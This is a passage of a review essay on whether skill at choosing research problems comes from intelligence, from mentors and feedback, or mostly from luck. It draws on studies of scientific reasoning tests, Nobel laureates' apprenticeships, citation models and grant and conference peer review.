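Other studies disagree on whether finding good problems requires strong reasoning ability. The psychologist Arlin tested people on *formal operations*, the abstract reasoning that Piaget regarded as the last stage of mental development, and on their ability to raise general questions about an ill-defined situation. All the best questioners were formal reasoners, but many formal reasoners asked poor questions, which suggests that reasoning ability is necessary but not sufficient. This would fit the impression that good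 taste requires good reasoning but that even brilliant people can lack it. But Kovar reports that when Cropper and colleagues repeated the study, 14% of the people who failed the reasoning tasks were excellent problem finders.

### Sternberg's tests of scientific reasoning

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell University, gives a more detailed account of what intelligence tests leave out. *Measuring Scientific Reasoning for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines* (Sternberg and Sternberg, 2017) divides thinking into three kinds of components. People use *metacomponents* to plan a task, monitor their work and evaluate the result, *performance components* to carry out the plan, and *knowledge-acquisition components* to learn what the task requires. They also use metacomponents to recognise and define problems. A number-series item presents a problem that is already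 defined, so it barely exercises this skill. Sternberg therefore expects that many people who are good at abstract puzzles will be less good at the same kind of reasoning in medicine, law or science.

The 2017 paper tests this on 124 Cornell undergraduates with three kinds of research task. In the first, a girl cries whenever her nanny collects her from nursery school, an onlooker concludes that the two get on badly, and the students have to think of other explanations. In the second, they design an experiment on whether coffee improves exam results. In the third, a researcher gives 200 pupils a new maths programme and credits it when their scores rise, and the students have to judge whether his conclusion is justified, which it isn't because he had no comparison group. The students also took two tests of fluid intelligence, in which they continued number series and picked the odd one out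 among sets of letters.

Scores on the research tasks had almost no correlation with scores on the fluid tests. Sternberg and Sternberg then ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. The research tasks formed one factor and the fluid tests another.

Their second study, of 149 undergraduates, gave less clear results. The letter test, a measure of fluid intelligence, now correlated with every research task, at between 0.18 and 0.36. Drawing conclusions correlated as strongly with the letter test as with designing experiments (0.36 in both cases). A new task, in which students played a journal editor and judged a reviewer's criticisms, correlated at 0.33 with the number series. Sternberg and Sternberg decided that this task was too unfamiliar to the students and had become largely a test of fluid ability. They may be right, but choosing a research direction often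 means judging unfamiliar material too. Setting aside a task because it correlates with intelligence also makes the remaining tasks look more separate from intelligence than they are.

*The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other* (Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg, 2019) extended the tasks to natural science. Among 88 students, the correlations with the fluid tests were again close to zero. In a second experiment, with 139 students, some saw each research problem as an open question and others saw it as multiple choice. The table shows how the combined scores correlated with ordinary tests.

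| Test | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Letter sets | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Number series | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| SAT reading | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| SAT maths | -0.13 | 0.01 |

The difference between the formats was statistically significant for the number series and SAT reading, but not for the other two. Sternberg and colleagues conclude that multiple choice makes a research task more like an intelligence test and less like science, where nobody supplies a list of options.

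This result may instead mean that intelligence helps more with judging ideas than with generating them. In the open version of the hypothesis task, students got a point for each valid explanation they could think of, and this count correlated at 0.91 with the whole open-question score. In the multiple-choice version, they picked the most plausible of five explanations. So the open version mostly measured generating ideas, while the multiple-choice version was closer to measuring judgment. If this difference explains the result, it would be a problem for the view that research taste is a separate ability.

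The factor analyses are also weaker evidence than they look. Sternberg and his colleagues used varimax rotation, which requires the factors to be uncorrelated. The analyses can therefore show that two groups of tests are distinguishable, but not that the abilities behind them are unrelated. Distinguishable traits can still correlate substantially, as height and weight do.

Unreliable tests also lower observed correlations. In the 2019 experiment, reliability was only 0.44 for the research problems and 0.65 for the number series, where 1 means no measurement error. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If 0.44 is about right for the multiple-choice questions, their correlation with the number series rises from 0.25 to about 0.47. The same correction raises the correlation for open questions only from 0.05 to 0.09,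 so measurement error can't explain that weak correlation. However, the students all attended a highly selective university, which would further shrink any correlation with intelligence.

A more basic difficulty is that students doing these tasks never have to decide whether nannies or coffee are worth studying. Sternberg and Sternberg acknowledge this and say that creativity or "taste in problems" is arguably even more important for a scientist than the skills they tested. Sternberg's group has since asked students to tell high-impact studies from low-impact ones, which is much closer to judging which problems are worth studying.

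### Weighing evidence against one's own side

Stanovich's argument concerns what people are inclined to do rather than what they can do. An intelligence test measures how well people reason when told to try their hardest, but not whether they look for evidence against their own opinions when nobody asks them to. *Myside bias*, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of what one already believes, could easily lead a scientist to choose the wrong direction. A researcher who has spent five years on a theory needs to notice when the results contradict it, but a clever researcher can think of more reasons to carry on.

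In 2007 Stanovich and Richard West reported two experiments with more than 1,400 university students. The students rated contentious factual claims in which they had a personal stake. For example, smokers and non-smokers rated the same claim about smoking, and the gap between their ratings measured the bias. Across eight such comparisons, students with higher cognitive ability showed very little sign of being less biased. This is stronger evidence of independence from intelligence than Sternberg's because the samples were much larger.

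But myside bias seems to be unusual. In 2016, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak assembled a long battery of rational-thinking tests, and total scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. A person's myside bias on one issue is also a poor predictor of their bias on another, so it may depend more on how strongly people hold a particular belief than on a general habit of mind. If so, a university couldn't select scientists who lack the bias, but it could ask someone with no stake in a project to decide whether the project should continue.

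### Hamming's lunch companions

The best-known account of able people choosing research problems badly comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he described eating lunch with the chemists there and asking them what the important problems of their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were doing their work at Bell Labs if it was not important and was unlikely to lead to anything important.

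Hamming thought that most of his colleagues were more than intelligent enough for first-class work but lacked courage and the habit of thinking about what mattered. He said that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a new way to attack one. He spent his Friday afternoons on large questions about where his field was going. He also thought that fame could ruin people's judgement, because prize-winners often refuse to work on the small problems that grow into large ones.

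Hamming's account of the chemists supports the view that problem choice depends on something other than intelligence, but what he describes is mostly not an ability. The chemists could apparently say which problems were important. They worked on others, perhaps because of incentives that a more intelligent chemist would also have had: a safe project reliably produces papers, and an ambitious one may produce nothing for years.

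Intelligence may matter more for another part of Hamming's account. He counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel and antigravity despite the enormous consequences they would have. Recognizing that a problem has become open to attack takes technical understanding, and more able people probably have an advantage there.

One of the chemists stopped Hamming that autumn to say that he had thought about the question all summer, and that it had been worthwhile although he hadn't changed his research. He soon became head of his department, while Hamming never heard of the others at the table again. But the chemist may already have been the ablest of them. Hamming's evidence also comes from one laboratory that hired only very able people, so differences in intelligence had little chance to show.

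## The case that research judgement is learned from feedback and mentors

Hamming's Friday afternoons were a habit that other people can copy. Many scientists think taste in problems is similar, in that hardly anyone starts with it and researchers acquire it by seeing which projects turn out well and by working beside someone who already chooses well. On this view, two equally intelligent people can differ greatly in taste because they had different supervisors, and even a brilliant newcomer will choose badly for some years.

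### When experience improves judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tries to explain why some professionals remain poor judges after decades of practice. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about the situation calls up a pattern from memory. Chess masters know an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which is why good moves occur to them before they calculate.

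People develop trustworthy intuitions only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that some visible cues reliably predict later outcomes, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under such conditions.

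Even plentiful feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Something similar could easily happen in a laboratory if a professor gives the best student and the most money to a project she has a good feeling about, then concludes from its success that her feeling was right.

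Scientists are experts at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that puts physicists and mathematicians among the professions where expertise develops, and personnel selectors and college admissions officers among those where it doesn't. Choosing a research direction is arguably more like admitting a student than solving an equation, because it is a bet on how something will develop over years. Researchers can misjudge even smaller decisions, such as how many participants an experiment needs. In a 1969 study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, to choose this number for various experiments, and their intuitive choices were poor. Experience may have taught them little here because an experiment that fails for lack of participants looks like one that fails because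 the idea was wrong.

### Fifty results a year, or one after ten years

Suppose a researcher wants to learn whether a surprising pilot result is a good sign, and that 60% of projects with such a result succeed, compared with 40% of projects without one. She completes 50 small experiments in a year, half of them with such a result. There is about a 92% chance that those experiments will succeed more often than the other half, if a tie counts as a coin toss.

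The second researcher starts one large project a year, and each takes ten years to judge. After twenty years she has ten results, which have about a 73% chance of indicating the right conclusion, compared with 50% for guessing. She also has to learn about many other signs from the same ten projects, and by then her field may use different methods.

But the first researcher has learned only about tactical choices from her fifty results. They could even make her strategic choices worse if they lead her to prefer questions that an experiment can settle in a week. Kahneman and Klein think professionals often become overconfident because they get ample feedback on short-term judgements and then trust themselves on long-term ones, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Feedback on most strategic choices in science fits that description, perhaps especially in alignment research.

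### Mentors as a substitute for waiting

A student who proposes a project can get an experienced mentor's opinion of it the same afternoon, instead of spending a year finding out for herself whether it was worth doing. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for his work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), suggests exercises based on this idea. In one, a researcher writes down possible projects, asks a mentor to score them, and then discusses the scores that seem surprising.

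Neel Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers to interpretability, uses "taste" to cover every open-ended decision in a project that has no obvious way of finding the right answer, including both choosing the topic and deciding whether to follow up an odd result. He compares acquiring taste to training a neural network on a few noisy examples, and advises students to predict what their mentor will say before they ask. He also tells beginners not to worry much about taste until they have learned skills with faster feedback, such as coding and running experiments. This is sensible advice from experience, but neither he nor Olah has compared people who follow it with people who don't.

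When a student learns judgement from a mentor, the mentor's own judgement limits how good hers can become. If the mentor's ratings correlate at 0.5 with how good projects turn out to be, and the student's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the mentor's, then the student's ratings correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with how good the projects turn out to be, provided that her departures from the mentor's ratings are random errors. AI developers who train models on the research community's reactions face a similar limit.

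The limit isn't absolute, because a student can apply the mentor's standards more consistently than the mentor does. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests and built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because the clinicians were inconsistent.

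Many mentors in AI safety seem to expect newcomers to develop taste later. A staff member at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, reports that a growing number of its mentors look mainly for skill at execution, and that several of the most highly regarded think people can learn taste on the job. They may be right, but mentors who need experiments done have reason to prefer good executors anyway. A critic of the programme agreed that people can often learn taste on the job, but added that many mentors who do good research don't themselves know what matters most for the field. Their students would then learn tactical taste but not strategic taste. The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg said on the podcast Night Science that he found a taste for important problems the hardest thing to develop in young scientists, which suggests that working in a good laboratory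 is often not enough.

### What Nobel laureates learned from their masters

The best-known evidence for apprenticeship comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's *Scientific Elite* (1977), which followed the careers of American Nobel laureates and drew on detailed interviews with 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. According to *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the interviews took place in the early 1960s and lasted for hours.

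In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton reports what Nobel laureates told Harriet Zuckerman about choosing problems. Almost all stressed finding problems as well as solving them, and they thought a sense of which problems were fundamental mattered most in their work. They typically said they had acquired this sense during their training. One recalled that a leading chemist had led him to look for important things rather than endless detail or slightly better accuracy. Another learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment was as hard as an important one, and often harder.

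Merton thought that masters passed on confidence as well as standards. When a novice watches a great scientist work on a hard problem for years and solve it, he learns that such problems are worth attempting. Later he is more willing to wait for an important problem instead of settling for a minor one. The chemists Hamming described, who could name the important problems but worked on others, may have lacked this confidence more than taste.

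Of the 55 American laureates whom Merton counts, 34 had worked as young men under other Nobel prizewinners. In a later count of 92 laureates, 48 had. Both counts are far higher than chance would produce and fit the view that masters teach taste. But Zuckerman interviewed people who had succeeded. Without interviews with less successful students of the same masters, we can't tell whether those students learned the same lessons and failed for other reasons. Successful people may also credit a famous teacher for a talent they already had.

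### Good mentors attract able students

The main difficulty for this argument is that students and mentors aren't matched at random. Merton reports that six universities produced 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the doctorates of future Nobel laureates, and that such universities attract a disproportionate share of the most promising students. In *Social stratification in science*, Bukodi (2024) uses Zuckerman's term for the process, "bilateral associative selection", in which masters look for gifted apprentices while gifted apprentices look for the best masters. Bukodi and colleagues found the same process in two case studies at Cambridge. A student who can recognise a great scientist before that scientist wins prizes may already have good research judgement.

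Famous mentors also help in ways that involve no teaching. A comment on *Teaching the Unteachable*, an online essay about what masters pass on, lists strong recommendations, the best equipment, useful contacts and freedom from teaching duties. Nobel laureates can also nominate their former students for the prize.

The most careful attempt to deal with selection is *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020). Ma and colleagues used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not, matching the two groups on 11 characteristics, including field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. The idea is that mentors with equal reputations attract equally able students, but future prizewinners have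 a still unrecognised skill at producing celebrated research. For the future prizewinners, they therefore included only students who had graduated before the prize.

In the raw data, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The figures were similar for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize and could hardly have predicted it. After adjustment for other differences, the ratios fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the Academy. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 2.9 and 1.0 to 2.0, so the effect on election to the Academy might be close to zero. But one adjustment was for the student's own citations, which removes part of the mentors' effect if good mentors teach students to choose problems that earn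 citations.

Several checks suggest that the two groups of students were equally able at the start. They got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners averaged fewer citations a year than the others (28 against 37), and only then overtook them. So their mentors can't simply have picked the students who already looked best. Ma and colleagues also found no significant IQ difference in a sample for which they had data from Mensa, a society that admits only people with IQs in the top 2%. If these students were members, this is weak evidence that the groups were equally able, because their scores would have varied little.

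The matching also leaves open explanations that no check on early careers can rule out. An able student may learn from other students which of two equally cited professors has the better ideas. An exceptional student may have done some of the work that later won the mentor the prize, so that the student's ability explains both successes. A mentor who has won a prize can also help a former student win one, even if the student graduated ten years earlier.

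Ma and colleagues suggest that the future prizewinners passed on *tacit knowledge*, meaning skills that are hard to put into writing, including how to select problems and frame questions, though the study did not measure taste. Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them. This favours the explanation, because these students weren't merely inheriting a fashionable subject, and a way of choosing problems would be just as useful on a new topic. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that students have to use this knowledge to break new ground themselves. The independent students may also have done best because the ablest students become independent soonest, whoever trained them.

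Other studies suggest that it matters who the mentor is and when the student works with them. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which having a mentor correlated at only 0.19 with academic success, so having just any mentor seems to help only a little. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors. Perhaps people learn most about choosing problems when they are about to choose their own. But selection is also stronger by then, because a laboratory head can read what applicants have already published.

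Good mentors probably improve their students' choices, since the raw advantage is large and some of it remains after a serious attempt to compare similar students. Nobody knows how much of the remaining advantage comes from taste rather than ability, contacts or better-written papers.

### What intelligence adds to feedback

Intelligence still matters if taste is learned, because some people learn more from the same experience. Kahneman and Klein write that "talent surely matters", since not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. But the amount of feedback limits how much even a fast learner can learn. If greater ability let the researcher with ten results in twenty years learn twice as much from each, her ten results would be worth twenty, and her chance of reading the sign correctly would rise from 73% to 81%. A less able colleague with fifty results would still be ahead, at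 92%.

This calculation probably understates how much intelligence helps, because it assumes that people learn only from their own projects. An intelligent reader can also learn from the thousands of research directions that have succeeded or failed in the history of science, without waiting ten years for each result. That record is biased, since researchers rarely write up failed projects, but it covers many more projects than any one career.

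Reasoning can also replace feedback altogether where a field has good theory. A physicist can decline to fund a perpetual-motion machine without having seen others fail. In a young field with little theory, her judgement would depend more on results that she or her mentors had already seen.

Talent may also affect which patterns a person can find. Kahneman and Klein note that the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters recognised only after someone led them through the position. If research is similar, a student of ordinary ability could learn from a mentor to recognise a good direction when someone else proposes it, but still rarely think of one on their own.

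## The case that the value of research can hardly be foreseen

Mentors can teach a student to recognise promising projects only if promising projects look different from the others before anyone has done the work. Some researchers who study science doubt that they look much different at that stage. In their view, chance explains most of the gap between a famous paper and a forgotten one, so even an extremely intelligent scientist would be only slightly better than her colleagues at choosing directions.

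### Discovery as variation followed by selection

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has worked out this view in the most detail. Simonton (2004) treats chance combinations of ideas as the primary cause of scientific creativity. Logic, genius and the spirit of the times only help or constrain the process. The theory builds on Donald Campbell's 1960 idea of *blind variation and selective retention*. Scientists produce many combinations of ideas without knowing which are good, test them, and keep the few that work.

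Simonton gives a formal version in *Scientific Creativity* (2021). Each possible solution to a problem has three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that it occurs to the scientist at the outset, its eventual usefulness *u*, and *v*, how far she knows that usefulness before trying it. Its creativity is

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

If a researcher has a reasonable hunch (*v* = 0.5) about an unlikely idea (*p* = 0.2) that turns out useful (*u* = 0.8), the idea scores 0.32. A standard method that she knows will work scores zero. Penicillin is at the other extreme. Mould got into one of Alexander Fleming's bacterial cultures while he was on holiday. He would never have planned such an experiment or had any reason to expect it to work, so *p* and *v* were both zero. Simonton cites Paul Thagard's analysis of 100 major discoveries, in which about a quarter depended significantly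 on chance.

The formula can't show that valuable discoveries are unforeseeable, because it defines foreseeable ones as uncreative. A physicist who correctly foresees that an experiment will settle an important question has chosen well, even if the formula gives her a low score for creativity. Simonton also accepts that scientists often work from informed hunches and can test an idea in a thought experiment before testing it in the laboratory. A more intelligent scientist could presumably reject more bad ideas that way, without having to run laboratory tests.

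Simonton's studies of creative careers also led him to the *equal-odds rule*. *Not Quite Equal Odds* explains that under this rule, the number of successful ideas is proportional to the total number of ideas. A scientist who wants twice as many important papers would then have to write twice as many papers, because choosing more carefully won't help. But *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* describes the rule as a constant probability of success that depends on a person's ability, so some people could still be better judges than others.

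### Where a scientist's best paper falls

The best-known evidence for the role of luck comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication.

Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because that was when they published most, not because they were more brilliant when young. The team tested this by randomly shuffling each physicist's citation counts among that person's papers while keeping the publication dates fixed. The shuffled careers showed the same pattern as the real ones.

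A physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they publish. In a career of 50 papers, the third is as likely to be the most cited as the forty-eighth. Sinatra and colleagues call this the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. The rule also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that it holds for other kinds of creative work.

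This counts against the view that scientists learn judgement from experience, because if they did, their later papers should be better. Perhaps they learn most of their judgement before their first paper, or perhaps improving judgement offsets declining fluid intelligence. Supervisors also often choose the problems for early papers.

### What the Q factor measures

The random-impact rule doesn't mean that all scientists are equally good. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which they were, with the citations of every paper drawn from the same distribution. It failed, partly because physicists whose other papers were well cited also had better best papers. The team then gave each scientist a personal factor, *Q*:

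citations after ten years = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper in the same way for everyone, while *Q* stays constant for each scientist. Suppose two physicists each write three papers, with luck of 1, 3 and 20. The first has a *Q* of 2, so his papers get 2, 6 and 40 citations. The second has a *Q* of 6, so hers get 6, 18 and 120. Her *Q* is three times his, but his luckiest paper still gets more citations than two of hers. With the estimated spread of luck, a random paper of hers would get more citations than a random paper of his about 79% of the time.

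*Q* is fairly stable. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the values of *Q* from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would produce. *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model by letting a person's *Q* rise for a period.

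Luck varies much more than *Q* does. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck is 0.93 and that of *Q* is 0.21, so *Q* accounts for about 18% of the variation in citations between papers, a correlation of 0.43. Someone who knew only the authors' *Q* values could pick the more cited of two papers about 64% of the time. *Q* probably varies more among scientists in general, because the sample leaves out everyone who gave up physics early.

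But "luck" here means only whatever varies among one person's papers. A physicist may know that one of her papers is important and the next four are minor, and the difference would still count as luck in the model. Sinatra and colleagues showed that papers by the same author vary enormously, but they didn't test whether anyone could have predicted which would do well.

Like counts of papers and patents, *Q* doesn't separate skill at choosing projects from skill at carrying them out. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as the ability to make the most of a randomly selected project, but the physicist with a *Q* of 6 might pick projects with three times the potential. The team calculated *Q* from the average of the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, so any steady skill at choosing projects raises *Q* and leaves *p* unchanged. They acknowledge that *Q* could also reflect a scientist's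 education, institution or field, and found no simple explanation for why it differs between scientists.

Similar findings might arise even without a difference in ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that they could if scientists cited papers at random and copied some of those papers' references.

### A citation measure of research taste

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *A Measure of Research Taste*, try to measure taste directly from publication records. They define it as a researcher's consistency in producing work with a high impact, as measured by citations. Their measure, called CAP, covers the papers a researcher published in a five-year period and the citations those papers had received two years after the period ended:

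CAP = the number of papers for which *C* − *A* − *P* ≥ 0

*C* is the paper's number of citations, *A* its number of authors and *P* the number of papers the researcher published in the period. Each extra paper therefore makes it harder for the others to count. Suppose a researcher publishes ten papers, each with four authors and 20 citations. Since 20 − 4 − 10 = 6, all ten count and her CAP is 10. If she also publishes 15 minor papers, *P* rises to 25 and her CAP falls to zero.

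The measure does reflect something other than output. Among leading researchers in four fields, CAP had a correlation of only 0.24 with the number of papers, compared with 0.87 for the widely used h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. But Koltun and Hafner admit that CAP has several faults. It favours fashionable fields, and all ten of the top computer scientists worked on computer vision, partly because the database covered that subject unusually well. Papers wrongly listed under someone's name raise *P* and can lower the score. The measure also can't distinguish between the many researchers who score close to zero.

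A more serious problem is that CAP leaves out projects that never became papers. Someone could start fifty projects with no idea which would work, publish the best ten and get an excellent score. The score would then reflect selection after the results were in, as in Simonton's theory, rather than taste. Like *Q*, CAP also rewards good execution as much as good choices.

### Reviewers' scores and the results of grants

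Grant review is a better test of foresight, because reviewers rate a project before it happens. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of specialists score applications, and each score becomes a percentile rank, where 0 is the best. The NIH then funds applications roughly in order of rank. The largest study of these ranks covers more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. It counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. Because every project was funded, receiving a grant can't explain why some did better than others.

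Among grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar records, a review score about 10 percentile points worse predicted 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that wasn't evident from the applicants' records.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better. Among these, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations (a correlation of about 0.09). When a grant with more citations than the median was compared with one with fewer, the more cited grant had the better score 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.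 Grants with percentiles of 2 or better got more citations than the rest, but between 3 and 20 the scores were of little use for predicting citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the best fifth of applications, and the agency could then choose among those by lottery or according to its priorities.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In the full set, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A loss of 15% is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. A difference of that size matters to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it would hardly help anyone choose between two proposals.

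Both analyses also cover only applications that had already scored well, and this range restriction tends to lower correlations. Percentiles for all applications are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29, compared with about 5.6 in the group that Fang and colleagues studied. If each percentile point mattered equally across the whole range, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth would imply one of about 0.4 across all applications. The same calculation from the full set of funded grants gives about 0.2. These are extrapolations, because nobody knows what most of the unfunded projects would have produced. But reviewers could be fairly good at judging proposals in general and still be almost useless at ranking the best of them.

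### Two committees and the same papers

Conference reviewers have an easier job than grant reviewers in one respect, because they can read the results of the research, but they still disagree a lot. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021.

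| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | about 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed especially little about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three were on both lists. Some of the wider disagreement was harmless. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about papers that had split the committees, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline.

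Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. They also looked up citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

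They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Range restriction probably explains some of this, because the accepted papers all had high scores. The reviewers' main score also combined importance with rigour and clarity. Among accepted papers, a separate rating of potential impact predicted citations better, but the correlation was still only 0.16. In the NIH data, by contrast, scores distinguished outstanding grants from very good ones but did little to screen out projects whose papers attracted few citations.

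The value of research can be hard to judge even after the field has first reacted to it. Wang, Song and Barabási found in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) that papers with exceptional long-term impact were the hardest to recognise from their early citations.

### How much a far more intelligent judge could gain

Some scientists do better than others throughout their careers, and reviewers' ratings beat chance, so success in research is not pure luck. But scientists usually have to choose among several projects that all look good, and expert ratings have done worst in those cases.

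However, poor predictions by experts don't prove that prediction is impossible. When two committees disagree about a finished paper, much of the disagreement comes from judges' errors, which a better judge could avoid. Averaging over more reviewers also reduces these errors, although a simulation by Cortes and Lawrence found diminishing returns. Some uncertainty would remain however good the judge was, because nobody can tell from a proposal whether a rival group will publish first or whether a new instrument will make the method obsolete.

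No judge's validity can exceed the square root of the share of the variation in value that is predictable from the information available at the start. The table shows what this means for a judge who reasons perfectly. The last column compares the expected citations of the judge's favourite among ten projects with those of a project picked at random, assuming that the projects vary in potential as much as luck does in the model of Sinatra and colleagues.

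| Share of variation that is foreseeable | Highest possible validity | Picks the better of two projects | Citations of the favourite of ten, relative to a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 60% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.50 | 67% | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 0.71 | 75% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 3.3 times |

If a quarter of the variation is foreseeable, a judge of unlimited intelligence would still pick the worse of two projects a third of the time. Her advantage over today's experts depends on how good they are. If their validity is 0.3, her favourite projects would earn less than a third more citations than theirs. If it is 0.09, as in the top fifth of NIH grants, hers would earn about 70% more. Studies of peer review haven't measured how well anyone could possibly choose, so the poor record of human reviewers is compatible with either a low limit, which would make extra intelligence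 nearly useless for choosing projects, or a high limit that people are far from reaching.

The limit on how much a judge can foresee also depends on what the judge knows. Someone who had read and understood every relevant paper could foresee more than a specialist who had read a few hundred, and a week of pilot experiments can reveal things that no amount of reading would. Where the outcome still depends mostly on chance, the best strategy is to start many projects on a small scale and continue only those that go well. Greater intelligence would then help mainly by making each attempt faster.

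## Does intelligence predict choice when choice is tested apart from execution?

Studies of grant review show how well experts predict the value of research, but they didn't measure the experts' intelligence. Studies of gifted children did measure intelligence, but the outcomes they tracked, such as patents and papers, depend on execution as well as choice. Very few studies have tested choice directly by measuring people's intelligence, having them judge research that someone else carries out, and checking whether the more intelligent people judged it more accurately.

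### Sorting famous papers from forgotten ones

Sternberg's group has come closest to testing choice apart from execution. In *The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact*, Sternberg, Todhunter and colleagues (2020) gave students 20 published studies and asked them which ten were highly cited and which ten were barely cited. The students had done none of the research, so skill at execution couldn't raise their scores. They also took the two short tests of fluid intelligence from Sternberg's earlier studies, Letter Sets and Number Series.

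The 2020 paper reports three studies with different students and materials. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* (Sternberg, Moravek and colleagues, 2025) reports a fourth.

| Study | Students | What they read | Highly cited papers | Average score out of 20 | Correlation with Letter Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first | 59 | Titles and abstracts | In at least two of three psychology textbooks | 14.5 | 0.21 |
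| 2020, second | 54 | Titles and abstracts | Over 1,500 citations | 15.3 | -0.10 |
| 2020, third | 106 | Titles only | Over 1,000 citations | 14.6 | 0.21 |
| 2025 | 75 | Titles only | Over 2,000 citations | 13.9 | 0.32 |

Guessing would score 10, so the students were clearly better than chance even when they saw only titles. They probably noticed how narrow some of the subjects were. One barely cited paper was about whether painting is as enriching for zoo elephants as people believe, and another was about pesticides at a single site in Bangladesh. In all four studies the students rated the barely cited papers as less rigorous and less useful. In the first two studies they also rated those papers as more creative, so they did not simply equate impact with novelty.

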